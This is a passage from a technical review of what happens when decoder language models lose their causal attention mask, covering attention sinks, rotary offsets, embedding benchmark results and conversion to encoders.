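If the first token instead has a score of 6 and the others stay at zero, *E* for the query at position 20 rises to about 422, because the exponential of 6 is about 403. *L* is still 80, so *m* falls to 80/502, or about 0.16. A strong attention sink at the start of the text therefore limits how far the output can move.

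The sink does much less to preserve the head's role. Suppose the first token's value vector is close to zero, so the token contributes little content. Under the causal mask, the other 19 tokens up to the query share 4.5% of the attention and supply nearly all of the content. Without the mask, they share 3.8%, while the 80 later tokens receive 16%. About four fifths of the content now comes from later tokens, the same proportion as in the head with no sink. The hidden state changes less only because this head adds so little to it, with or without the mask.

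The mixing formula is exact as long as the head's inputs stay the same, which they do in the first layer. From the second layer on, the earlier tokens have different hidden states too, so their part of the mixture is no longer the old causal output. If $\hat o_i^{\text{earlier}}$ is the average over the query and earlier tokens in the unmasked run, the total change is

$$o_i^{\text{unmasked}} - o_i^{\text{causal}} = (1 - m_i)\left(\hat o_i^{\text{earlier}} - o_i^{\text{causal}}\right) + m_i\left(\bar v_i^{\text{later}} - o_i^{\text{causal}}\right)$$

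Here *m* and the average over later tokens also come from the unmasked run. The first term is the indirect effect of altered hidden states on the links the mask already allowed. The second is the direct effect of the new links. Anyone who has saved both runs can compute the two terms for each head. In the first layer, the indirect term is zero. For the last token of a text, the direct term is zero in every layer, so any change there must come through other tokens' hidden states.

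The sink in the example may not persist in higher layers either. Without the mask, the first token can attend to the whole text, which may change the key that gave it a score of 6.

### Distances that training never covered

The scores of later tokens are hard to predict in a decoder with rotary position encoding. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in Llama decoders adapted to fill in hidden tokens. The reversal curse is the failure of many language models to use a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. For example, a model trained on sentences that give a person's name and then a description may be unable to name the person when given the description.

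Lv and colleagues argue that simply removing the mask would expose the model to positive offsets, which it never met in training. Their solution is to change the product of query and key only where the key comes later:

$$\text{score} \propto \begin{cases} q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j) & j \le i \\ q_i \cdot (R_{i-j}\, k_j) & j > i \end{cases}$$

A token one step ahead then gets the same rotation as a token one step back, so every offset stays within the range covered in training.

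Rotary position embedding splits the query and key into pairs of dimensions and rotates each pair by its own angle per step. In the standard setting, a head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs, with angles from 1 radian per step down to about 0.0001. If the unrotated query and key stay the same, each pair contributes a cosine wave to the attention score as the distance between their positions varies.

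An invented previous-token head with only two pairs shows the effect. Let the angles be 1 and 0.1 radians per step, and let both waves peak at an offset of −1. The score at offset *d*, before the usual scaling, is

$$s(d) = \cos(d + 1) + \cos\big(0.1\,(d + 1)\big)$$

| Offset from the query | −7 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rotary score | 1.79 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 0.56 | −0.03 | 1.79 |
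| Score with the changed product | 1.79 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 0.27 |

With the ordinary formula, the head scores 2.00 for the previous token, 1.54 for the query itself and 0.56 for the next token. The next token gets the same score as the token at −3 because the curve is symmetrical around its peak at −1. Removing the mask would not turn this head into a next-token head, but it would give a score of 1.79 to the token five places ahead, although no one designed or trained the head to attend there.

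A real head has many more angles, which can cancel such side peaks. If all its waves peak at −1, the scores are symmetric around that offset, so training that lowers the score at −7 also lowers the score at +5. If the waves peak at different offsets, this symmetry disappears, and causal training does not directly limit the scores of later tokens. The slow waves are more predictable than the fast ones. Between −1 and +1, a wave with an angle of 0.1 falls from 1.00 to only 0.98, while one with an angle of 1 falls to −0.42. A preference that relies on slow waves should therefore extend to nearby later tokens, but one that picks out an exact neighbor may not.

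The changed product avoids unseen offsets but no longer distinguishes left from right. In the example, the next token now ties with the previous one at 2.00 if their keys match the query equally well before rotation. A researcher who saw this pattern in an unmasked decoder could easily mistake it for learned attention to both neighbors. Running the test with both formulas would be a useful check, because a head's preference for later tokens is more credible if it appears with both.

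Task scores after training suggest that unseen distances matter in practice. Lv and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B to fill in hidden tokens, with and without the changed product. Without it, the model learned more slowly and did worse at recalling names from descriptions. They attribute this to the model using some of its weight updates to adjust to the new positions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage in an unmasked decoder with no further training comes from unseen distances.

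### Scores with the mask removed

BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of removing the mask without retraining, as the starting point for their conversion recipe. They tested Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B (a pruned Llama model) and instruction- or chat-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

BehnamGhader and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the model's final hidden states to identify each word's part of speech, whether it belonged to a name, and where phrases such as noun phrases began and ended. They trained one classifier per task and left the model's weights unchanged. Switching off the mask reduced accuracy most in phrase detection, from 86.10% to 76.50% in Sheared-LLaMA and from 88.23% to 78.24% in Llama-2, but only from 87.53% to 85.66% in Mistral. On names, the two Llama models lost about 4 points each, while Mistral gained 0.6. Part-of-speech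 accuracy fell by less than 2 points in all three models.

The classifier could adapt to the unmasked hidden states, so the losses can't be due to its being fitted to the old ones. Either some information about phrases disappeared, or it became harder for a linear classifier to extract. Information about parts of speech mostly survived, perhaps because it depends more on the word itself.

The other tests used the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of 56 English datasets for tasks such as search, clustering and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. BehnamGhader and colleagues turned each text into a single vector, called an embedding, by averaging the final hidden states of its tokens. Removing the mask lowered Llama-3-8B's average score from 43.98 to 30.56, below the 38.33 of a BERT model without contrastive training, but raised Mistral-7B's from 42.46 to 46.86.

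The effect varied widely between tasks. In Llama-3, the search score fell from 15.17 to 3.90 and the clustering score from 36.84 to 14.27. The classification score, for which the benchmark trains a classifier on the embeddings, fell less steeply, from 67.41 to 57.89. This fits what the word tests suggest, which is that the embeddings still contain much of the information but the distances between them now reflect meaning poorly. About half of Mistral's total gain came from the ten sentence-similarity datasets, where its score rose from 58.59 to 71.04, while its clustering score barely changed.

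These full-benchmark figures don't perfectly isolate the effect of the mask, because the causal models used a weighted average, which gives later tokens more weight, while the unmasked models used a plain one. BehnamGhader and colleagues chose whichever method worked best for each setup. They also report a comparison on 15 of the datasets that uses the same method for causal and unmasked models, but it excludes Llama-3. Each cell gives the causal score followed by the unmasked one.

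| Model | Last token only | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 27.72 → 21.16 | 33.03 → 30.26 | 34.99 → 30.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.23 → 34.47 | 45.83 → 38.22 | 47.85 → 37.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.12 → 25.17 | 43.00 → 50.07 | 44.01 → 45.20 |

The difference between Mistral and the Llama models appears with either kind of average. Mistral gains 7 points with the plain average but only about 1 with the weighted one. This would be expected if seeing later text helps early tokens most, because the plain average gives those tokens more weight.

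The last-token column measures only the indirect effect, because the direct term is zero at that position. Sheared-LLaMA loses 6.6 points there, more than with either average, so altered hidden states elsewhere in the text are enough to damage the model's output even at a position where no head has gained a new link. Llama-2 gains slightly at the same position, so the indirect effect isn't always harmful.

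Other groups have found similar losses. In *Token Prepending* (2024), which proposes a different way to get embeddings from decoders, bidirectional attention over the input sentence cut the average score on sentence-similarity tests from 76.86 to 43.70. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) tested a partly bidirectional mask that lets tokens in the same segment of a prompt attend to one another. Models fine-tuned with a causal mask performed poorly when evaluated with this one, so partial unmasking can evidently do harm too. All these findings are task scores, and a score could be poor even if many heads kept their roles and a few disrupted the rest.

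### Showing a decoder later text with the mask in place

Removing the causal mask without retraining gives tokens access to later text, but it also makes heads attend in a direction they never used in training. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha et al., 2025) introduced echo embeddings, which provide that access without the new direction. The method keeps the causal mask, gives the model the same text twice, and averages the hidden states of the second copy only. The prompt asks the model to rewrite a paragraph, gives the paragraph, and then gives it again as the supposed rewritten version.

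In the second copy of "The dog chased a cat", the token "The" can attend to "dog", "chased" and "cat" in the first copy. This requires only leftward attention at distances the model has already used. An induction head would be well suited to part of this task, because at the second "The" it attends to the "dog" that followed the first "The". Springer and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so the role of induction heads here remains a hypothesis.

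The echo embeddings paper tested whether the second copy of the input contains information about later text. It used GPT-4 to generate sets of three sentences with the same beginning, where two endings had similar meanings and the third had a different one. When each sentence is given once to a model with a causal mask, the hidden states of the shared beginning are identical in all three. With echo embeddings in Mistral-7B, the averaged hidden states of the beginning were typically closer to each other in the two sentences with similar endings than to those in the third.

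Springer and colleagues also repeated the untrained unmasking test on 28 of the benchmark's datasets, using a plain average throughout. The table shows their results beside those of BehnamGhader and colleagues, who ran their own version of echo embeddings on all 56. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the two studies used different datasets and prompts.

| Model | Study | Causal | Unmasked | Echo |
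|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Springer and colleagues | 40.14 | 35.77 | 49.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | Springer and colleagues | 47.27 | 43.03 | 56.99 |
| Mistral-7B | Springer and colleagues | 49.03 | 58.24 | 59.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | BehnamGhader and colleagues | 43.98 | 30.56 | 45.32 |
| Mistral-7B | BehnamGhader and colleagues | 42.46 | 46.86 | 50.26 |

The model with echo embeddings scores above the causal baseline in every row, so access to later text does not in itself hurt the Llama models. Llama-3 has that access in both the unmasked and the echo condition, yet the scores differ by almost 15 points. Unmasking most likely does damage because it provides later text through attention links, distances and hidden states that did not occur in training. In Mistral, the two conditions differ by only 1.5 to 3.4 points.

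Echo embeddings are an imperfect control, because they also change the prompt and double the length of the text. The extra length probably doesn't explain the gain. When Springer and colleagues halved the input so that the total number of tokens stayed the same, Mistral scored 49.02 on the full benchmark, compared with 48.64 for the full-length version and 42.38 for the causal baseline. The wording of the prompt also made little difference, and every echo prompt they tried beat every ordinary one. A stricter control would place an unrelated text of equal length before the one being embedded, which would keep the length the same and the prompt similar but give the model no access to later text.

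The size of the echo gain also depends on the baseline. On the full benchmark, the two groups report similar echo scores for Llama-2, 45.84 and 45.36. But Springer and colleagues measured a causal baseline of 40.29, while BehnamGhader and colleagues, who used the weighted average and different instructions, measured 44.54. The gain is 5.6 points in the first study and 0.8 in the second, so it is a poor measure of how much a decoder loses by not seeing later text.

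### The Mistral anomaly

Two groups have found that Mistral-7B improves when they remove its mask, using different prompts and different instruction-tuned versions of the model. Its hidden states are also unusual. BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through each model with and without the mask, then measured the cosine similarity between each token's two hidden states at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

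In Sheared-LLaMA and Llama-2, the similarity between hidden states with and without the causal mask was low at almost every layer and position, while in Mistral it was very high throughout. Two other test paragraphs showed the same contrast. Similarity was also high in Mistral's base model, so instruction tuning can't be the cause. In the two Llama models, similarity was low even for tokens near the end of the text, which have few later tokens to attend to. This again suggests that much of the disruption spreads indirectly. Llama-3 was not tested, so it is not known whether its hidden states diverge in the same way.

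Mistral's hidden states change little overall when the causal mask is removed, but the test with shared beginnings shows that the removal took effect. BehnamGhader and colleagues applied the test to 35 sets of sentences, such as three that begin "She loves to travel in summer" and go on to mention cold places, chilly places or hot ones. With a working causal mask, the hidden states for the shared beginning would be identical in all three. In unmasked Mistral, those from the sentences about cold and chilly places were more alike, so the small change includes useful information about later text.

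Unseen rotary distances can't fully explain the damage to the Llama models, because Mistral also uses rotary encoding and is damaged less. Mistral's heads must be less sensitive to those distances, or its later layers must handle the result better.

BehnamGhader and colleagues speculate that Mistral's developers pretrained it with bidirectional attention for at least part of the time, for example as a prefix language model. Springer and colleagues mention the same suspicion, but neither group tested it. The idea is plausible because models trained with both masks do keep working when the mask is changed. Samuel and Charpentier trained models on a mixture of causal and masked objectives, then evaluated them with a prefix mask, which had not been used in training. For most of the mixtures, scores were more than one percentage point higher than with the causal mask. In *GPT or BERT* (2024),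 a smaller model trained on both objectives could also do a limited form of prefix language modelling without specific training for it.

The bidirectional part of training can be small. *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024) describes NorMistral-11B, a Norwegian language model that used next-token prediction for 90% of its training and MNTP for the other 10%. The paper presents the model as suitable for use with a causal, prefix or fully bidirectional mask. If Mistral's developers also included bidirectional training, a modest amount might have been enough for the model to work without the causal mask.

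This evidence shows that mixed training can lead to tolerance, but not that every tolerant model had mixed training. Parts of the Mistral result have other possible explanations.

The high cosine similarity could be partly an artifact of a few very large dimensions. A hidden state in Mistral-7B has 4,096 dimensions. To take an invented example, if one dimension had a value of 300 in both runs and the other 4,095 had unrelated values of about 1, the cosine similarity would still be about 90,000/(90,000 + 4,095), or 0.96. BehnamGhader and colleagues do not report the similarity with the largest dimensions removed, so their result doesn't rule this out.

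Inflated similarity would explain the hidden-state result, but not the 12-point rise in Mistral's sentence-similarity score or why its phrase detection stayed within 2 points of the original. For the contrast with Llama to be an artifact, the Llama models would also have to lack the large dimensions that inflate similarity, or lose them when the mask is removed. This is easy to check by removing the largest dimensions, or subtracting each dimension's average over many tokens, and computing the similarity again. The similarity between hidden states of unrelated tokens in a single run would be a useful baseline. If that is also 0.95, a similar figure between masked and unmasked runs is little evidence that removing the mask leaves the hidden states mostly unchanged.

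Another possibility is that Mistral's heads simply give later tokens little weight. A small *m* in the mixing formula keeps each head's output close to the causal one, so the hidden states really would stay similar. A strong sink could keep *m* small, as in the example where it fell from 0.80 to 0.16, and so could low rotary scores for positive offsets. The heads might still take in enough information from later tokens to improve the embeddings. Mistral's tolerance would then be accidental and would not require any bidirectional pretraining. Measuring the future attention share of every head in Mistral and Llama-2 would show whether the two models differ in this way.

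The roles of individual heads would be more informative than the average share. Next-token prediction under a causal mask does not train heads to attend to the next token. If unmasked Mistral had several heads with a sharp peak at +1, and disabling them worsened its embeddings, that would be good evidence for bidirectional pretraining. A single peak at some later offset would not be enough, because a rotary score can produce one by chance, as the two-angle example shows. The same search would have to be run on Llama-2 to show how many such heads appear in a model whose performance drops when it is unmasked.

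*Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), a follow-up study, gives some indirect evidence against the pretraining explanation. It compares a Mistral embedding model with one built from a diffusion language model, which had bidirectional attention in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned both with bidirectional attention on the same data, then blocked attention to later tokens and tested them on BRIGHT, a search benchmark that requires reasoning. The diffusion-based model's performance fell substantially more. Mistral thus seems to rely less on later tokens than a model that used them throughout pretraining. But Mistral could still have had a short period of prefix training, which might have taught it to use later tokens without depending on them strongly. Fine-tuning also changed both models before the test.

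Mistral's developers could settle the question most directly by disclosing which masks they used. Otherwise, the best available test is the one in *GPT or BERT*, which measures next-token loss on the second half of a text while the first half has either a causal or a bidirectional mask. This test doesn't require retraining Mistral. It changes only how the model reads the first half, and the loss doesn't depend on a method for averaging hidden states.

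The test would need other models for comparison. A model trained on mixed objectives, such as those of Samuel and Charpentier, would show the effect of training with both masks, and Llama-2 would show the effect in a decoder that performs badly with the mask off. If reading the first half bidirectionally lowered Mistral's loss on the second, as it should in a model that had learned to use a prefix, the pretraining explanation would become much stronger. If the loss rose slightly, a low future attention share would be the better explanation. The test should also include several decoders whose training is fully published and purely causal. If even one of them improved in the same way as Mistral, improvement would no longer be a reliable sign of bidirectional pretraining.

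## Attention sinks once later tokens are visible

As the mixing formula showed, a strong attention sink at the first token limits how much a head's output can change when a decoder loses its causal mask, provided the sink remains. In TinyLlama, a small decoder, it remains when the upper layers lose their mask, but unmasking the lowest three layers changes attention drastically. Models trained with bidirectional attention also form sinks, often on other tokens. Most of this evidence comes from attention averaged over heads or from counts of heads above a threshold, so it reveals little about the role of any particular head.

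### Why the first token attracts attention in a causal decoder

The softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one for every query, even if no token is relevant to that query. Two accounts of sinks start from this constraint. The key-bias account describes how the first token comes to absorb the surplus attention, and the over-mixing account describes why that is useful.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) developed the key-bias account in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its hidden state never depends on the rest of the text. In Llama-3-8B, this state becomes far larger than those of other tokens after the first few layers, because a few of its dimensions take extreme values. The first token's key then points in a different direction from other keys, at a small angle to the queries of most other tokens.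 This angle gives it high attention scores even though the key is short. Its value vector is also short, so the attention it receives adds little to the head's output, and the token works much like a constant added to the softmax denominator.

To test this, Gu and colleagues trained decoders with about 60 million parameters and gave each head a key bias, a learned key that belongs to no token and is paired with a zero value vector. Their sink metric is the percentage of heads whose average attention to a given token exceeds 0.3, measured on 100 sequences of 64 tokens. In the ordinary model, 18.18% of heads had a sink on the first token. With the key bias, none did, 73.34% had a sink on the bias instead, and the loss barely changed. With a learned value but no learned key, 17.53% of heads still had a sink on the first token.

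They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each pair of tokens separately and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. Only 0.44% of heads then had a first-token sink, but 30.24% did when they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one. This suggests that sinks come at least partly from the sum-to-one constraint, which also applies to bidirectional heads. Heads should therefore still have surplus attention after the mask is removed, though it may go to different tokens.

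The over-mixing account comes from Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. Attention averages information across tokens, and after many layers of averaging the tokens' hidden states can become too similar to be useful. A head that sends most of its attention to a token with a short value vector changes the hidden states very little, which slows the mixing. Barbero and colleagues express this as a limit on how much a small change in token *i* at the input can affect token *j* after *L* layers:

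$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Each path runs from token *i* to token *j* through one token per layer. The $\bar\alpha$ terms are attention weights summed over heads, with an extra term for the part of a hidden state that bypasses attention, and *C* limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed. In a model with one head per layer that sends 80% of its attention to the sink, a path with three links between different ordinary tokens has a weight of at most 0.2³, or 0.008. Removing the mask adds paths through later tokens, so this account gives no reason to expect bidirectional models to lack sinks.

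In their main experiment, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens' hidden states. The change spread much further when they left out the special token that normally begins the text. But removing that token may have harmed the model in other ways. In one of their small models, trained with the special token always in first place, leaving it out removed the sink but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends similarly on its first token, the extra spread could be a symptom of general malfunction.

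Training runs with different text lengths avoid this problem. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text and found almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long, but many when they were longer. The models reached similar losses. The increase in sinks matches the account's prediction that longer texts need stronger sinks, but it doesn't directly show that sinks prevent mixing.

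Neither account requires the sink to be at the first token. The causal mask makes that token visible to every query, but two results from Gu and colleagues show that visibility isn't enough to make a token a sink. When they limited attention to a sliding window, the earliest token still visible to a late query typically did not become a sink. When they filled a text with copies of one token, the percentage of heads with a first-token sink fell from 97.49% to zero in Mistral-7B. Averaging identical values gives the same value, so every copy had the same hidden state as the first, including the extreme values, and attention spread over all the copies. GPT-2 XL adds a learned vector for each position, which makes the copies differ, and its percentage fell only from 77.00% to 62.28%.

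The first token in these models therefore differs from the others in its hidden state, which develops without information from any other token. Removing the mask allows information from later tokens to reach that state.

### Unmasked, reversed and first-token-masked layers

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Both Ways and No Sink*, changed the mask in the top *k* layers of a decoder and kept the causal mask in the rest, without changing its weights. Most of their analysis concerns TinyLlama-1.1B, which has 22 layers. A converted layer could be fully bidirectional or use one of the masks below.

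```
query     reversed               first token hidden
The        0   0   0   0   0      0   0   0   0   0
dog       -∞   0   0   0   0     -∞   0   0   0   0
chased    -∞  -∞   0   0   0     -∞   0   0   0   0
a         -∞  -∞  -∞   0   0     -∞   0   0   0   0
cat       -∞  -∞  -∞  -∞   0     -∞   0   0   0   0
```

In a reversed layer, each token attends to itself and later tokens. When the first token is hidden, the remaining tokens attend in both directions but not to the first, which in Llama models is normally a special token with no meaning of its own.

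To score named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations), Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final hidden states. For sentence tasks, they averaged the final hidden states into an embedding and tested it on 15 MTEB datasets. They also plotted attention, averaged over all the heads in each layer, for eight randomly chosen sentences.

With the causal mask in place, attention in TinyLlama's first three layers was fairly spread out. It concentrated on the first token from layer 4 and became somewhat less concentrated from layer 10. Unmasking the layers with sinks left the sinks in place and changed attention to earlier tokens only slightly, while task scores improved moderately. Unmasking any of layers 1 to 3 drastically changed their attention, and scores fell sharply at *k* = 20, the first setting that unmasks layer 3. Lin and colleagues suggest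 that the changed attention explains the fall. They don't report whether the sinks in higher layers disappeared at that setting.

Reversed layers had no first-token sink, because only the first token could attend to itself. Tokens attended more to themselves and their neighbors. Reversing only a few layers gave better scores than making them fully bidirectional, especially for entity recognition, but scores declined from *k* = 6 as more layers lost access to earlier text. The last token in a reversed layer is visible to every query, just as the first is under a causal mask, yet the averaged map of the final layer shows attention near each query rather than a new sink at the end. Like the sliding-window result, this suggests that visibility alone does not create a sink.

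Of these three masks, hiding the first token in the top layers gave the best peak scores in TinyLlama, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If a head gives the first token 80% of its attention, hiding that token multiplies the head's other weights by five. A head that contributed almost nothing can then have a large effect on the hidden states. In the top layers, this evidently helps the embeddings more than it disrupts them.

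Hiding the first token in all 22 layers moved the sink to the second token, and hiding the first two moved it to the third. Scores were then about the same as with ordinary bidirectional layers. In the causal layers, the sink moves because no later token can attend to the first in any layer, so the rest of the text is processed as if the first token had been deleted. With rotary encoding, shifting every position by one makes no difference. The second token can now attend only to itself in these layers, and it develops the kind of hidden state that the first token had.

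When only the top layers hide the first token, the second token has already taken in information from the first in the layers below. This may be why no replacement sink forms. Lin and colleagues similarly speculate that tokens pick up information about their own positions in the early layers.

### Hiding the first token in trained encoders

The same treatment also raises the scores of decoders that other groups had already trained as embedding models. Lin and colleagues tested embedding models based on 7-billion-parameter decoders. E5-Mistral keeps its causal mask, while NV-Embed-V2 was trained for embedding with bidirectional attention. Sentence-task scores are averages over the 15 datasets.

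| Model | Change, without further training | Sentence tasks | Entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral-7B | None | 68.4 | 57.9 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Top layers unmasked | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Top layers unmasked, first token hidden in them | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| NV-Embed-V2 | None | 74.7 | 70.7 |
| NV-Embed-V2 | First token hidden in some top layers | 75.8 | 85.9 |
| GTE-Qwen2-7B | None | 70.9 | 71.5 |
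| GTE-Qwen2-7B | All layers bidirectional, first token hidden in some top layers | 74.1 | 80.2 |

NV-Embed-V2 gains 15.2 points on entity recognition but only 1.1 on sentence tasks. Its training targeted whole-text embeddings, so the hidden states of single tokens may have had more room to improve. The gain suggests that attention to the first token still matters in this model after bidirectional training, but this is inferred from a task score. Lin and colleagues present no attention maps for the model, and their experiment doesn't identify the heads responsible.

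Lin and colleagues used validation data for each task to choose how many layers to convert and how many would hide the first token, then scored the chosen setting on test data. The unmodified models had no comparable tuning. Choosing among a few dozen settings is unlikely to explain a 15-point gain on new data, but it could account for part of a 1-point gain. They also acknowledge that the best settings vary between datasets and are hard to determine. Their result therefore doesn't justify hiding the first token by default in converted decoders.

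Lin and colleagues group GTE-Qwen2-7B with NV-Embed-V2 as a decoder turned into an encoder and describe such models as typically bidirectional in all layers, but they don't specify which mask the released version applies. A user can check by changing the last token of a text and comparing the earlier tokens' hidden states before and after. If those states are identical, the mask is causal. The test should load the model with the same code as the experiment, because the mask is set in code and not stored in the weights. If GTE-Qwen2-7B is causal, its gain of 8.7 points includes the effect of unmasking, and E5-Mistral becomes the closer comparison.

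### Sinks in models trained with later tokens visible

Gu and colleagues also trained a small prefix language model of the same design, with about 60 million parameters, and used the same 0.3 threshold to identify sinks. The first five tokens of each text formed the prefix and could attend to one another, while attention in the rest of the text remained causal. A sink still formed on a single token, but that token could be any in the prefix instead of always the first. The extreme hidden-state values appeared on the same token.

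A prefix of five tokens is very short compared with the 2,048-token training texts, so a small change to the mask was enough to end the first token's special status. Every token in the text can attend to all five prefix tokens, and none of the five is limited to attending to itself. The experiment counts heads but doesn't follow any particular one. It also tests only a small model, so it doesn't show where sinks form in large prefix models.

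*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* examines sinks in three larger models, all masked diffusion language models: LLaDA-8B, trained with bidirectional attention from the start; MMaDA-8B, a multimodal model built from LLaDA; and Dream-7B, the converted Qwen2.5 decoder. It identifies sinks in individual heads at each generation step. LLaDA's sinks often stayed in place for several steps and then vanished or moved. Dream's often began at the rightmost masked token and moved left as the model filled in the text. MMaDA's were mostly static. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) draws on these findings and also describes sink positions as depending on the generation step.

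The sinks often fell on tokens with little content. In 30 generated texts per model, whitespace and mask tokens each accounted for about 37% of detected sinks in LLaDA, while in Dream mask tokens accounted for 32% and whitespace for 9%. The researchers suggest that Dream's more positional pattern reflects its causal pretraining. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their training data and in whether a position predicts its own token or the next one.

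Dai and colleagues also found that sinks in LLaDA and Dream move and are weaker than those in Llama and Qwen decoders. In one example from LLaDA-style generation, the most-attended position in the first layer moved from around 17 to 34 and then to 46. But only about 2% of the sink-like tokens they detected were mask tokens. They averaged over heads, which could hide mask-token sinks that occur in only some heads. Their texts and generation settings may also explain part of the gap. To separate these causes, a researcher could count sinks in the same texts twice, once per head and once after averaging.

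The diffusion models depended less on any one sink than Llama-3.1-8B, a causal model, did. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* blocked attention to the strongest sinks during generation and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Blocking one sink cut Llama's accuracy from 85% to 2%, LLaDA's from 76% to 75% and Dream's from 82% to 79%. Blocking ten cut LLaDA's to 55% and Dream's to 75%. The comparison isn't quite even, because a single token absorbs much of the attention in the causal model, and blocking it removes more attention than blocking one of several sinks in a diffusion model. The paper also chose Llama's sink differently, using only the last token's attention. A fairer test would block enough sinks to remove the same total attention in each model.

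Moving sinks, like the fixed ones in causal decoders, have short value vectors. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 ordinary tokens in each of two models. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. Bidirectional models thus also direct surplus attention to tokens that add little, even though they have no causal order that always puts one token first.

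Zhang and colleagues then added a special sink token that was visible to every other token but could attend only to itself, like the first token under a causal mask. They converted Qwen2.5 decoders into diffusion models with and without it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, the sink token raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 35.21 to 48.91 and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 59.50 to 61.31. A few other scores fell slightly. The token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the start, and about as well with its value vector fixed at zero.

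These results show that a stable sink can help a bidirectional model that has learned to use it. Zhang and colleagues did not test an added token that could attend to the rest of the text, so the results don't show whether the token has to be isolated.

### The first-token hypothesis

In the TinyLlama results, unmasking the lowest layers does much more damage than unmasking the others, possibly because it disrupts the sink. No study cited here has tested this hypothesis directly. Under the causal mask, a given first token has the same hidden state in every text, so each head can learn queries that match one constant key. Once the early layers are unmasked, the first token takes in information from later tokens, and its key varies with the text. If the key no longer matches the queries, the sink weakens, and heads that used to do little start mixing information between tokens.

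It would also explain why sinks survive when only the upper layers are unmasked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first token's hidden state has a length of 1,000 by the upper layers, and a newly unmasked head there adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to it. The state turns by only about one degree. If a head in an early layer added the same vector when the state had a length of 10, the state would turn by about 63 degrees. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's state becomes very large after the first few layers in Llama-3-8B.

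Some results count against a broader version of the hypothesis. BERT's separator tokens attract strong attention even though their hidden states depend on the text. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens in the first two positions throughout training, the sink moved to the second token, which can attend to the first. A model can therefore learn to use a token as a sink even if that token isn't isolated. The hypothesis applies only to a decoder that learned to rely on an isolated first token and then loses its mask without retraining.

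There is also a simpler explanation for the damage. The lowest layers may contain previous-token heads and other local heads, which later tokens could disrupt directly. Higher layers would then receive poor information even if the sink stayed intact.

The measurement that would test the hypothesis is how consistent the first token's key is across texts, taken head by head together with the attention that token receives. For *N* texts that begin with the same token, the consistency of a head is the average cosine similarity between its first-token keys in each pair of texts:

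$$C_h = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{a<b}\cos\left(k_1^{(a)}, k_1^{(b)}\right)$$

Under a causal mask this is exactly 1 in every head. A researcher could compute it for TinyLlama under four masks.

| Mask | What the first token attends to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal in all layers | Itself | Consistency of 1, strong sink |
| Layers 4 to 22 unmasked | Itself in layers 1 to 3, then the whole text | Consistency close to 1, strong sink |
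| All layers unmasked | The whole text | Lower consistency, weaker sink |
| All layers unmasked except for the first token's row | Itself | Consistency of 1, sink restored |

The last mask is the most informative because it keeps every other link to later tokens. It is the mask that Zhang and colleagues used, applied to an existing first token in a model with no further training. If the sink does not return even though the first token's key is constant again, changes in the other tokens' queries must be weakening it.

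The consistency score needs a baseline, since keys in a head may be similar for all tokens. Placing the same word at position 10 in every text would provide one. The attention score also needs its usual correction for evenly spread attention. As a control for the last mask, the researcher could let the token at position 10 attend only to itself and leave the first token unmasked.

Comparing task scores under the last two masks would show whether losing the sink causes the damage. If restoring the sink brings back most of the lost accuracy, that would strongly support the hypothesis. If the sink returns but scores stay low, disrupted local heads are the more likely cause. Running the same test on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B would show whether a more stable sink helps explain why Mistral still performs so well without the causal mask.

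## Retraining the unmasked decoder as an encoder

Removing the causal mask makes most decoders worse at representing text, but brief retraining usually makes them better text encoders than they were with the mask. The standard recipe is to remove the mask, train the model to predict hidden tokens, and then train it contrastively. The retrained weights stay close enough to the originals to suggest that many heads keep their roles. However, most of the evidence is task scores and comparisons of whole weight matrices, which can't show what a single head does.

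### The conversion recipe

Without the causal mask, next-token prediction becomes trivial because a head can copy the next token. Blocking only the link from token *i* to token *i* + 1 wouldn't solve the problem, because token *i* + 2 could attend to *i* + 1 in the first layer, and token *i* could then get the answer from *i* + 2 in the second. The target token therefore has to be removed from the input.

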